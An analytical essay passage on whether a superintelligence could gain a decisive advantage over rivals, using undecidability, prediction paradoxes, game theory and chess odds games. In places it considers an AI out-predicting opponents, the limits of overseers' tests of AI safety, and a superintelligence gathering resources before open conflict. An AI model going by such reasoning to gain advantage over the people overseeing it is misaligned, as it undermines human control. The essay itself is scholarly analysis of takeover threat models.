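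This ignorance probably wouldn't put anyone at a disadvantage in a conflict. Most mathematicians are confident that ZF is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts, even though ZF can't prove it. Even if someone knew *S*(6), they couldn't in practice use it as a time limit for testing six-state machines, because no physical computer could run for that many steps.

### Questions with deadlines

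Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is technically decidable for them. An observer could wait until the computer stopped or, as Tipler pointed out, returned to an earlier state. But even with a few hundred bits of memory, the wait could be hopelessly long. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, is a diagonal result that takes running time into account.

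Let *f*(*n*) and *g*(*n*) be two time limits for inputs of length *n*. In its usual modern form, the theorem states that if *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *g*(*n*) as *n* grows, then some problem can be solved within *g*(*n*) steps but not within *f*(*n*) steps. (The function *g* must itself be easy to compute, as all the usual ones are.)

The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A program *E* reads the text of a program *P*, simulates *P* on that same text until the longer limit runs out, and gives the opposite of *P*'s answer if *P* has finished. If some program solved the same problem as *E* within the shorter limit, its text could be padded with blank comments until the simulation had time to finish. *E* would then give the opposite answer on that text, contradicting the assumption that the two programs solve the same problem. The logarithm allows for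 the extra time that simulation takes.

Some problems, for example, can be solved in 2ⁿ steps, but no program can solve them in *n*¹⁰⁰ steps or any other fixed power of *n*. One is predicting what an arbitrary program will do within 2ⁿ steps. This limit matters more to a planner than the original halting problem does, because it concerns finite questions that can be answered, but too late.

However, the theorem is about the worst cases among ever longer inputs, and doesn't show that any particular program of moderate length lacks a shortcut. It also partly favours the finite-knowledge reply, because more computing time never stops bringing new problems within reach. A superintelligence with far more computing time than its rivals could therefore solve some problems that they could not solve in time.

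### Has undecidability blocked useful work?

Engineers routinely run into the limits these theorems set. No antivirus program can recognise all malicious programs without ever raising a false alarm, and tools that look for errors in software must miss some, report some that don't exist, or sometimes fail to give an answer. But Rice's theorem is about judging arbitrary programs, and engineers can design programs that are easier to judge. They do this by writing programs in restricted forms or by writing a proof along with the program.

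However, most of the individual questions that have been proved undecidable from the standard axioms concern infinite sets, the consistency of axioms, or machines and equations that logicians built for the purpose. There seems to be no known case in which such a question held up work on a drug, a weapon or a cipher. This is only moderately reassuring, because an engineer who gets stuck rarely finds out whether the problem was undecidable or just hard.

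For a long time, mathematicians could say the same about their own open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, can also be stated as a question about whether a single machine halts. In 2016, Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson presented a machine in *Three announcements* with 744 states that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. Joseph Shunia reduced the number of states to 120 in September 2026, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 95 a month later. As far as anyone knew, these machines might run for ever and nobody would ever be able to prove it.

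On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and runs to 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. So none of the three machines will ever halt. The largest has more than three times as many states as the smallest machine whose halting is known to be undecidable in ZF, which shows how little the limit for a whole class of machines reveals about one member of it.

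Another famous problem was solved besides the Riemann hypothesis. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and wrote out its results in full in Lean. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the day the Riemann proof came out.

These proofs do not weaken Turing's or Gödel's theorems. They settle single cases, and nobody has a general procedure or ever will. They also don't show what share of open problems AI will be able to solve. But they show that a long record of human failure is poor evidence that a truth is out of reach. People had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Checking the proof took about a day, because each step of a proof is routine to check even when the proof is hard to find.

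### A limit on knowing how far one can predict

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to derive a more practical limit from these theorems. The paper concerns an agent's prediction horizon, the longest time for which its forecasts stay accurate enough. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so an initial error of ε grows to at least *C*ε*e*^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow and *C* is a constant. If the agent can tolerate an error of δ, its forecasts can last at most

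*T* = (1/λ) log(δ / *C*ε).

Ganguly's main claim is that an agent that reasons by computation can't work out its own horizon for "arbitrary deterministic environments". To do so, it would have to verify its forecasts for every starting point and every length of time, a task Ganguly connects to the halting problem.

The claim is plausible in that generality, but Ganguly only sketches a proof. A full proof by this route would have to show how to build, for any program, an environment in which the agent's forecasts stay accurate if and only if the program never halts, and Ganguly doesn't do this. Ganguly also argues that a consistent reasoner may be unable to verify its forecasts because it can't prove its own consistency. That doesn't follow unless verifying the forecasts would also prove consistency. Finally, Ganguly infers that because there are infinitely many possible agents, at least one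 must face a true but unprovable statement about its forecasts, but there could be infinitely many agents and none that faces such a statement. Ganguly claims only to work out what known limits jointly imply for agents, not to prove a new incompleteness result.

Even if a full proof is possible, the limit would again apply to a general procedure. For a single system with known λ and *C*, the formula gives an upper bound on the horizon. Weather forecasters learn how far ahead they can predict by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed, rather than by proof. A general can learn how far to trust a forecast of an enemy's fuel supplies in the same way, without a method that works for every possible environment.

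### The premise repaired

We can repair the first premise by dropping the word "exotic" and saying that the results rule out universal guarantees. For many ordinary kinds of question, no method can always give the right answer, and for others no method can always give it in time. A superintelligence could therefore find a great many hostile programs, but it could not have a test that identifies all of them and nothing else. The same theorems apply to human overseers, who can't have a test that correctly sorts every possible AI system into safe and unsafe.

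With this premise, the finite-knowledge reply works only if a decisive advantage doesn't depend on such guarantees, which is not obvious. In some games, one player has a winning strategy that no program can carry out. A superintelligence also may not be able to count on avoiding the cases in which its method fails, because Turing's proof shows how to construct such a case from the method itself, and an opponent with access to the method could try to do so.

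## Can a weaker opponent exploit the limits on prediction?

Turing's program *C* defeats a halting checker by obtaining the checker's prediction of what *C* will do and then doing the opposite. A very simple device can use the same trick against other predictions. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one.

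A contrarian is any agent or device that finds out what someone has predicted it will do and does the opposite. A predictor that has to reveal its prediction to a contrarian will always be wrong. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the action, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the contrarian makes *A* = not-*P*. The predictor would therefore need *P* = not-*P*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) uses these equations to set out what philosophers call the paradox of predictability. It seems paradoxical because, in a deterministic universe, a predictor that knew the laws of nature and the complete state of the world should be able to work out what any agent or device will do.

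Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine inside the universe can't fully predict its own future. Donald MacKay held that a prediction of someone's choice is true only if it would still hold after that person heard and believed it. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) argues that in cards, business, love and war, people often care more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option they take.

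A contrarian gains less than it seems by defying a prediction. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The contrarian will then choose 1, and Rummens and Cuypers point out that everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. The predictor can therefore plan around the right answer even though it can't print it. It can even control the box, because anyone who wants a red light only has to predict green. Scriven replies to this kind of objection that a contrarian with many options is harder to predict. If there are a hundred options, knowing that he will avoid the one announced still leaves 99.

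The paradox also depends on disclosure. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* lists three conditions: the predictor makes a prediction, the contrarian device receives it, and the device doesn't malfunction. If any of these fails, a perfect predictor and a contrarian device can exist in the same universe. Nobody in a conflict has to announce what they expect the enemy to do, so a weaker opponent needs another way to learn the prediction. It could try to compute the prediction itself or infer it from the stronger side's actions.

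### Computing the prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg works out how complex a predictor and its opponent have to be. His predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows it unlimited time and memory.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. An opponent who flips each guess produces this sequence:

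| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The majority predictor is wrong every time, even though the sequence just alternates. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit would soon get this sequence right. But flipping that predictor's guesses gives 11111…, which the majority predictor gets right after one mistake.

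Legg shows that the construction works against every predictor that a computer can run, producing a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. Guessing at random doesn't protect a predictor, because the opponent can simulate it, estimate which bit it is less likely to guess, and choose that bit. The predictor then does at most negligibly better than chance.

The opponent's sequence need not be much more complicated than the predictor. A sequence's complexity is usually measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million bits of alternating 1s and 0s have a very short program ("print 10 half a million times"), but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits. The choice of programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount. A program can produce the flipped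 sequence by running the shortest program for the predictor *p* and flipping its output. The extra code adds at most a constant number of bits, *c*, so the complexity of the flipped sequence is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*.

A complex enough predictor can nevertheless learn to predict every opponent up to a given complexity. For any *n*, Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* and is itself only slightly more complex than *n*. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck, and the predictor can't always tell a stuck program from a slow one, so Legg builds in the number of programs of up to *n* bits that keep producing bits forever. Once that many programs have produced enough bits, the predictor stops waiting for the rest. Storing this number takes about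 *n* bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

A predictor *p* that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* can't have complexity much below *n*. It doesn't learn its own flipped sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than *n*. The flipped sequence has complexity at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, so *K*(*p*) must be greater than *n* − *c*.

In a contest, this means that a predictor with a billion-bit program can't learn to predict every opponent with a two-billion-bit program. It might, however, learn to predict every opponent whose program is slightly shorter than its own. The theorem guarantees that some opponent is unpredictable even to a predictor that good, but that opponent is about as complex as the predictor, so the theorem doesn't protect a much simpler one. A complex predictor isn't necessarily a good one, though, and even a huge one may fail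 to predict some simple opponents. A superintelligence also couldn't prove that it had no such weaknesses. Legg shows that beyond some *n*, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, a consistent system of axioms can't prove that any given predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Trust in very general predictors would therefore have to come from testing them.

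Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time. An opponent who runs the predictor's program and flips its guesses also needs enough computing power to finish before the move is due. Legg notes that his argument carries over to measures that include time or memory, because nearly all of the time and memory goes into computing the guess, and flipping it adds almost none.

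More computing power also lets a predictor learn to predict its opponents. Legg describes one short program that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach. After 20 bits, it tries about 2 million programs for about 2 million steps each, or about 4 trillion steps in total, to predict opponents that have used at most 2 million. This brute-force search takes roughly the square of the number of steps the opponent uses. A predictor that already has its opponent's program can run that program instead of searching for it.

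Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* models this question as a game between a predictor and an evader. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) explains that both choose a bit simultaneously each round, so neither sees the other's current choice. Hibbard finds that, for any limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade every predictor that does. He calls the game an arms race in computational resources, and his software experiments suggest that this is also true for programs with modest resources. A superintelligence with far more computing power than its rivals would have the advantage in this game.

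Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion in the 1960s. Scriven's contrarian has the same information as the predictor, so he can repeat the predictor's calculation without having to hear the prediction. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), object that this assumes both sides can finish calculating. The more either side calculates, the more the other has to calculate to keep up, so there may be no amounts of computing that are enough for both. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor finishes, but a predictor that doesn't finish has to guess.

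Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a contrarian whom it can't predict. They deny that there could be a contrarian whom no predictor could predict, which Scriven's argument requires. A weaker opponent would also need such a contrarian to be possible, because it is one particular contrarian with limited computing power, and the superintelligence may be able to out-calculate it.

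### Seeing the prediction

None of this matters to an opponent who can see the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers fix a time for the prediction and a later time for the action, and the contrarian learns the prediction in between, so calculating faster doesn't help the predictor. Ismael likewise argues that no amount of information, time or computing power would let a predictor correctly tell her box what it will do.

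A predictor's actions can reveal its prediction even if it never announces it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to insure him against collisions. The driver realises that the agent expects him to crash, and he may take more care and prove the agent wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence moved its defences to the harbour where it expected an attack, an enemy who saw them move would attack somewhere else.

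The more options the enemy has, the less it gains from seeing the prediction. Suppose there are *n* equally good options and a successful surprise is worth *u*. An enemy who chooses at random picks the predicted option with probability 1/*n*, so by Scriven's formula, knowing the prediction is worth *u*/*n*. This knowledge raises the chance of surprise from 50% to 100% if there are two harbours to choose from, but only from 99% to 100% if there are a hundred.

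Scriven therefore advises a side with a secret source of good predictions not to act on them until it can make a very large gain, because acting on them alerts the other side. In the Second World War, when the British located a convoy by breaking codes, they sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane to be seen near it, so that the enemy would blame the plane. The need for secrecy makes predictions less valuable, because the side that has them can't act on them freely.

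But a superintelligence wouldn't always need secrecy. It could wait to act until the enemy had no time left to change course. Rummens and Cuypers consider a very fast predictor that does this, and object that it is hardly predicting any more, only waiting. In a fight, waiting would work just as well. There are also many predictions that an enemy can't defy. A garrison with ten days of food and no way to get more will run out in ten days whether or not it hears the forecast.

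### Can two sides predict each other?

The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits on prediction that don't depend on computing power. He introduced them in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and restated them more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). His theorems cover any "inference device", his term for anything that predicts, observes, remembers or controls.

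Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history *u*, a device has a setup *X*(*u*), which includes the question it is answering, and gives a yes-or-no answer *Y*(*u*). The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?" For example, a weather forecaster infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if she answers correctly in every history in which she considers either "Will it be cloudy?" or "Will it be clear?"

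No device can infer everything about the universe that contains it. Suppose we ask a device at nine o'clock whether its answer at ten o'clock will be "no". It will be wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no". The proof does not depend on the laws of physics. It would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for a machine that could solve the halting problem.

This places a very narrow limit on knowledge of the enemy. Any other device could answer such a question truthfully, as Ismael notes in *The Open Universe*, and so could the same device at any other time. The device is only unable to predict its own present answer, which a general planning an attack wouldn't usually need to know.

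Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices, which he calls Bob and Alice. We ask Bob, "Is Alice answering 'yes'?" and we ask Alice, "Is Bob answering 'no'?" Bob is right only if the two answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ. So one of them is wrong, however intelligent they are. In general, no two devices can infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

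The theorem allows Bob to infer Alice when Alice can't infer Bob, so one side may be able to predict the other without being predictable in turn. In a group of devices that can be set up independently of each other, at most one can infer all the others. Scriven had earlier reached a theological version of this conclusion, that monotheism is the only form of theism compatible with omniscience. The theorem doesn't establish that a device that can infer all the others exists, or that it would be the most intelligent one.

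Wolpert also defines "strong inference". One device strongly infers another if, for every setup of the second device and every yes-or-no question about its answer, the first has a setup that puts the second into that setup and guarantees that the first answers the question correctly. This is closer to emulating a machine than to forecasting what it will do, and it doesn't mean very accurate prediction or great intelligence. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are linked, but under a mild condition every device has some possible device that strongly infers it. A commander who guesses the enemy's plans correctly nine times out of ten can benefit from those guesses without strongly inferring the enemy.

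Wolpert's theorems are about guarantees, and the limit on mutual prediction almost disappears if near-certainty is enough. Bob or Alice must be wrong only when one answers a plain question about the other and the other answers a negated one. If that combination is rare enough, each can be right almost all the time. The limit is stronger if the setups are statistically independent. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both could score 1/2, which means being right about three times in four. But if one scored 1, the other could score at most 1/4, so this kind of limit can restrict the weaker predictor more.

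### Tossing a coin

An opponent who can neither see the prediction nor compute it can still toss a coin. The standard example is a game called matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show them at the same time. The predictor wins a point if the pennies match, and the evader wins a point if they don't. The predictor's score is:

| | Evader shows heads | Evader shows tails |
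|---|---|---|
| Predictor shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Predictor shows tails | −1 | +1 |

If the evader shows heads with probability *q*, the predictor averages 2*q* − 1 points a round by showing heads and 1 − 2*q* by showing tails. If *q* is 0.6, the predictor can gain an average of 0.2 points a round by always showing heads. If the evader chooses by flipping a fair coin, *q* is 0.5 and both averages are zero, so even a superintelligence can do no better than draw on average.

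When two players each have finitely many options and one side's gain is the other's loss, each side can guarantee an average result, called the value of the game, by randomising in the right proportions. This is the minimax theorem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that players can compute suitable strategies in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table listing the result for each pair of options. A weaker player can therefore play a small game perfectly with an ordinary computer, but nobody could write down such a table for a whole war.

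The coin flips also have to be unpredictable to the superintelligence. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a short starting string called a seed. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) explains that such numbers only have to look random to observers with limited computing power. A superintelligence might have enough computing power to find the pattern, or it might steal the seed. People are also bad at making up random sequences in their heads, because they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. Scriven recommends a device based on quantum events, which on the usual view of quantum theory are unpredictable in principle. Flipping a physical coin in a closed room would probably also work.

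Some real contests, such as penalty kicks, bluffs in poker and the timing of patrols, resemble matching pennies because they involve hidden choices between options of similar value. In these contests, adding options helps the evader. Scriven considers a Soviet planner choosing which American city to bomb, when the United States can properly defend only one city and would stop an attack there 75% of the time. If the planner has two cities to choose from, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time, and with five, it succeeds 15% of the time.

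Choosing at random doesn't help in chess, where both players can see the whole board and someone who picks moves by tossing a coin is hard to predict but easy to beat. It doesn't suit long projects either, since nobody can build a weapons factory by choosing each step at random. And players can only randomize among options they have thought of, so randomizing is no defence against an attack that nobody on the weaker side has imagined.

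Even when hidden choices matter, randomising secures only the value of the game, which depends on each side's options and resources. Suppose a convoy can take a road or a mountain track, and a patrol can guard one of them. If the convoy meets the patrol, it loses everything. Otherwise it delivers all its cargo by road, but only half by the track. The convoy's best plan is to choose at random, taking the road one time in three, which delivers a third of its cargo on average whichever route the patrol guards. If the track were as good as the road, the convoy could deliver half on average. But if the other side has a second patrol, it can guard both routes, and the convoy delivers nothing even if nobody can predict its route.

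## Does winning require a perfect strategy?

The convoy's best plan fits into one sentence, and its captain can carry it out with a die. But Michael Rabin showed in 1957 that there are games one player can always win even though no computer program can produce the winning moves. If beating a rival were like winning such a game, no finite amount of knowledge would guarantee success.

### Rabin's game

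In a review of Rabin's paper, Suppes (1958) sets out the game. Two players, whom we can call Ann and Ben (Rabin's I and II), both know a function *g* that turns positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, and a program can compute *g*. They play three moves:

1. Ann picks a number *i*.
2. Ben sees *i* and picks a number *j*.
3. Ann sees *j* and picks a number *k*. She wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*. Otherwise Ben wins.

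For example, if Ann picks 5 and Ben picks 12, Ann needs a *k* for which *g*(*k*) = 17. The game involves no hidden information and no chance.

Let *G* be the set of all values that *g* takes. Ben wins whenever *i* + *j* is outside *G*. If infinitely many numbers are outside *G*, one of them is always larger than *i*, so Ben always has a winning reply.

Rabin made the winning replies impossible to compute by choosing a *G* that logicians call a simple set. A program can list the members of *G*, and infinitely many numbers are outside *G*, but any program that lists infinitely many different numbers will list a member of *G*. To build such a set, we number all programs and run them side by side. The first time the *n*th program prints a number larger than 2ⁿ, we put that number into *G*. A program that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one larger than 2ⁿ, so at least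 one of its numbers is in *G*. Most numbers are still outside *G*. Only programs 1 to 29 can contribute a number below a billion, so *G* has at most 29 members in that range.

Suppose a program *f* gave Ben a winning reply *f*(*i*) to every *i*. Another program could then print 1 + *f*(1), 2 + *f*(2), 3 + *f*(3) and so on. These would all be outsiders, and there would be infinitely many of them because each sum is larger than its *i*. No program can print such a list, so *f* doesn't exist, and Ben has a winning strategy but can't compute one.

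Rabin also showed that if Ben always uses the same computable strategy, Ann can find a way to beat it after finitely many plays, without seeing his program. She picks 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and writes down the sum after each of Ben's replies. Meanwhile she computes *g*(1), *g*(2), *g*(3) and so on. At least one of Ben's sums must be in *G*, so a value of *g* eventually matches a sum she has written down. She then repeats the *i* that led to that sum, Ben gives the same reply, and she already knows the winning *k*.

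The result depends on Ann being free to choose *k* as large as she likes. If *k* could be at most a million, Ben could compute the first million values of *g* and avoid them all. Even with no limit on *k*, Ben can almost always beat the *G* described above by picking *j* at random between 1 and a billion, or between 1 and *i* if *i* is larger. His chance of hitting a member of *G* is then less than one in 30 million. Random guessing doesn't work for every simple set, because in some cases the numbers outside the set become so rare that Ben would almost never hit one. But it shows that a program with a source of random numbers can win almost every time at a game that has no computable winning strategy.

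### Strategies with no computable best response

Most rivals meet more than once, and a related result applies to repeated games. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

A best response to an opponent's strategy is one that does at least as well against it as any other strategy. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a program can play a strategy to which no program can play a best response. Later rounds count for less in these games, which is what "discounted" means. Vicki Knoblauch proved a similar result in 1994 for the prisoner's dilemma scored by the long-run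 average payoff over endless rounds.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses a strategy that sets tests. Suppose Ben cooperates as long as Ann does, except that rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. Test *t* depends on what program number *t* does when given its own number as input. If the program stops with output 0, Ann should cooperate in that round. If it stops with any other output, she should defect. If it never stops, she may do either. Ben doesn't know the answers in advance, but he keeps running the programs for longer and longer. If he ever finds that Ann got a test wrong, he defects forever.

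If Ann always passes, she averages 3 points a round, since the tests become too rare to affect the average. But no program can always pass. Suppose a program chooses Ann's moves. Someone could write a second program that works out Ann's move in test *n* and outputs 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. This second program also has a number, *k*. If Ann cooperates in test *k*, it outputs 1, so she should have defected. If she defects, it outputs 0, so she should have cooperated. Ben eventually discovers the mistake, and from then on Ann averages at most 1 point a round.

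Dargaj and Simonsen give exact conditions for such strategies under average payoffs. Ben has a computable strategy that has a best response, but no computable best response, if and only if one of his moves can hold Ann below her highest payoff in the table. Checking this takes a single pass through the table. For Ben's strategy and Ann's best response to also form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by switching alone, Ann must have at least two moves, and the repeated game must have an equilibrium that gives her more than the amount Ben can hold her to.

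Rock-paper-scissors fails the first test because no move of Ben's can stop Ann from getting the top payoff. If his moves come from a program, she can run it and choose the winning reply. The stag hunt passes both tests. In this game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ben can hold Ann to 1 point, but hunting stags together forever is an equilibrium that gives her 3.

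The equilibrium condition fails whenever one side's gain is the other's loss. Any points Ann received above the amount Ben could limit her to would come at his expense, so he would do better to stop rewarding her right answers. The trap therefore makes more sense between parties with something to gain from each other, as in trade or arms control, than between parties whose interests are wholly opposed.

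It also needs a very long game. If we number programs in order of length, a program of 100 characters has a number *k* with more than 200 digits, and test *k* comes in round 2ᵏ. With discounting, rounds that late hardly matter. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, everything after round 1,000 carries about 0.004% of the total weight. Against a fixed program that doesn't randomise, a list of 1,000 well-chosen moves is therefore almost as good as a best response, although finding the list may take a great deal of computing. Such a list doesn't help if the payoff is a long-run average, because no finite number of rounds affects the average. For that case, Dargaj and Simonsen cite a proof by Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang that some quickly computable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma has no computable response that comes close to the best. But no real conflict goes on for ever, and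 these results don't cover strategies that randomise.

### An undecidable card game

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, found undecidability in a game that people actually play, the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering*, which has more than 20,000 different cards. They showed how to set up a two-player game so that the cards carry out the steps of any Turing machine. A row of creatures serves as the machine's tape. Each creature's type stands for one of 18 symbols, and its strength shows how far it is from the square the machine is reading. Other cards replace each creature that dies with a new one of a specified type, and these replacements are the machine's instructions.

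Once the machine starts, neither player has any choices left. The first player wins if the machine halts. If it never halts, the game loops forever, which the rules count as a draw. A program that could always determine the result would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Biderman (2020) went further by letting the players choose numbers for the machine to read before it starts. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not always determine whether a player can force a win in this version.

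Given the right draw, a legal 60-card tournament deck can set up the original machine on the first turn, but the player must first generate unlimited resources and remove every card from the opponent's hand. The deck also includes a card that wins the game outright for anyone with the right lands and a creature of each colour. Churchill and colleagues leave the player without a blue creature so that this card can't work until the machine halts. Someone in a position to build the machine could therefore win instead. The row of creatures must also be able to grow without limit, which is impossible on a real table. Churchill and colleagues cite Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn's observation that almost every real game is trivially decidable, since a program could in principle search every way the game could go.

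Real conflicts have limited resources and end at some point, so they don't meet the conditions of these theorems. They may still be far too complicated for anyone to find the best strategy, as chess is.

### Beating a rival without perfect play

Chess has finitely many positions, so each side has a best strategy, but nobody knows what these strategies are or whether White can force a win. Even so, chess programs have long been stronger than any human.

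Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

With equal ratings, *E* is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so how far either player is from perfect play doesn't matter.

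ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, 2804 points in December 2026. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, and at 3829 in a related variant called Chess324. If these ratings were comparable with Carlsen's, Stockfish's expected score against him would be 0.9994 using the first rating and 0.997 using the second. This comparison is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings solely against other engines, as ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns, and the two Stockfish ratings aren't for standard chess.

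Hardly anyone now tests engines against humans in normal games, because the result is too predictable. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who works on versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero that start without a piece. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), he writes that he is "pretty sure" one of them would win every standard game against any human, though it might give up a draw in many thousands of games.

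Human players sometimes beat much higher-rated opponents. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) covers a win by Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, over Andrey Esipenko. "Super-GM" usually means a grandmaster who has been rated above 2700, so the gap was probably around 800 points. At that gap, the weaker player can expect one point from every hundred games.

Even a 1% chance of success matters if the weaker side needs to succeed only once. Over 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had only a 0.06% chance, as the larger of the two engine leads would suggest, that figure would be about 6%. A side that has to win every time therefore needs a much larger lead than one that only has to win most of the time, but it doesn't need perfect play.

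### How much material is skill worth?

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one of the usual pieces. These games measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, and the Leela project has run many of them.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that an engine playing without a knight beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of a similar match against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the scores of Nakamura's games at three different handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games against 17 players who had an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games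 against an engine that gave up its queen for only a knight.

| The engine gave up | Opponent | Time for each human player | Points, engine to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15 to 3 |
| Knight | Liang | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14 to 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5 to 4.5 |
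| Rook | 17 players, average rating about 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22 to 9 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14 to 20 |

Xiong, who has been rated above 2700 in blitz (very fast chess), was the only player to win the prize. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games in which the engine played without a queen.

Humans did much better with more time. Liang drew four and lost six of his ten blitz games, but won one and drew three of the other four. In Jerusalem, the humans had 90 minutes each, while the engine played at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Kaufman estimates that, at rook odds, humans play about 600 points better in slow games than in blitz.

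Kaufman estimates that at slow time controls, a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect to score about 0.76 per game with the extra knight. On the usual count (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), a full set of pieces apart from the king is worth 39 points, and a set without a knight is worth 36. So the best humans, given enough time to think, could overcome the engine's superior skill with about 8% more material. Kaufman considers this count misleading at the start of a game, but the advantage is modest on any count.

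Everyone in Jerusalem who won with an extra rook played at 97% accuracy or better, as measured by another engine, and some players lost despite scores above 90%. Most people play far below that level, so even an extra rook would not be enough for them to win.

Chess may understate what skill can do in the wider world. A chess player can't build factories, recruit allies or delay the game until the two sides have equal forces. A superintelligence that started with few resources might do all of these things before an open conflict. But odds games show that superior skill doesn't always beat superior resources, and that giving the weaker player time to think can change the result.

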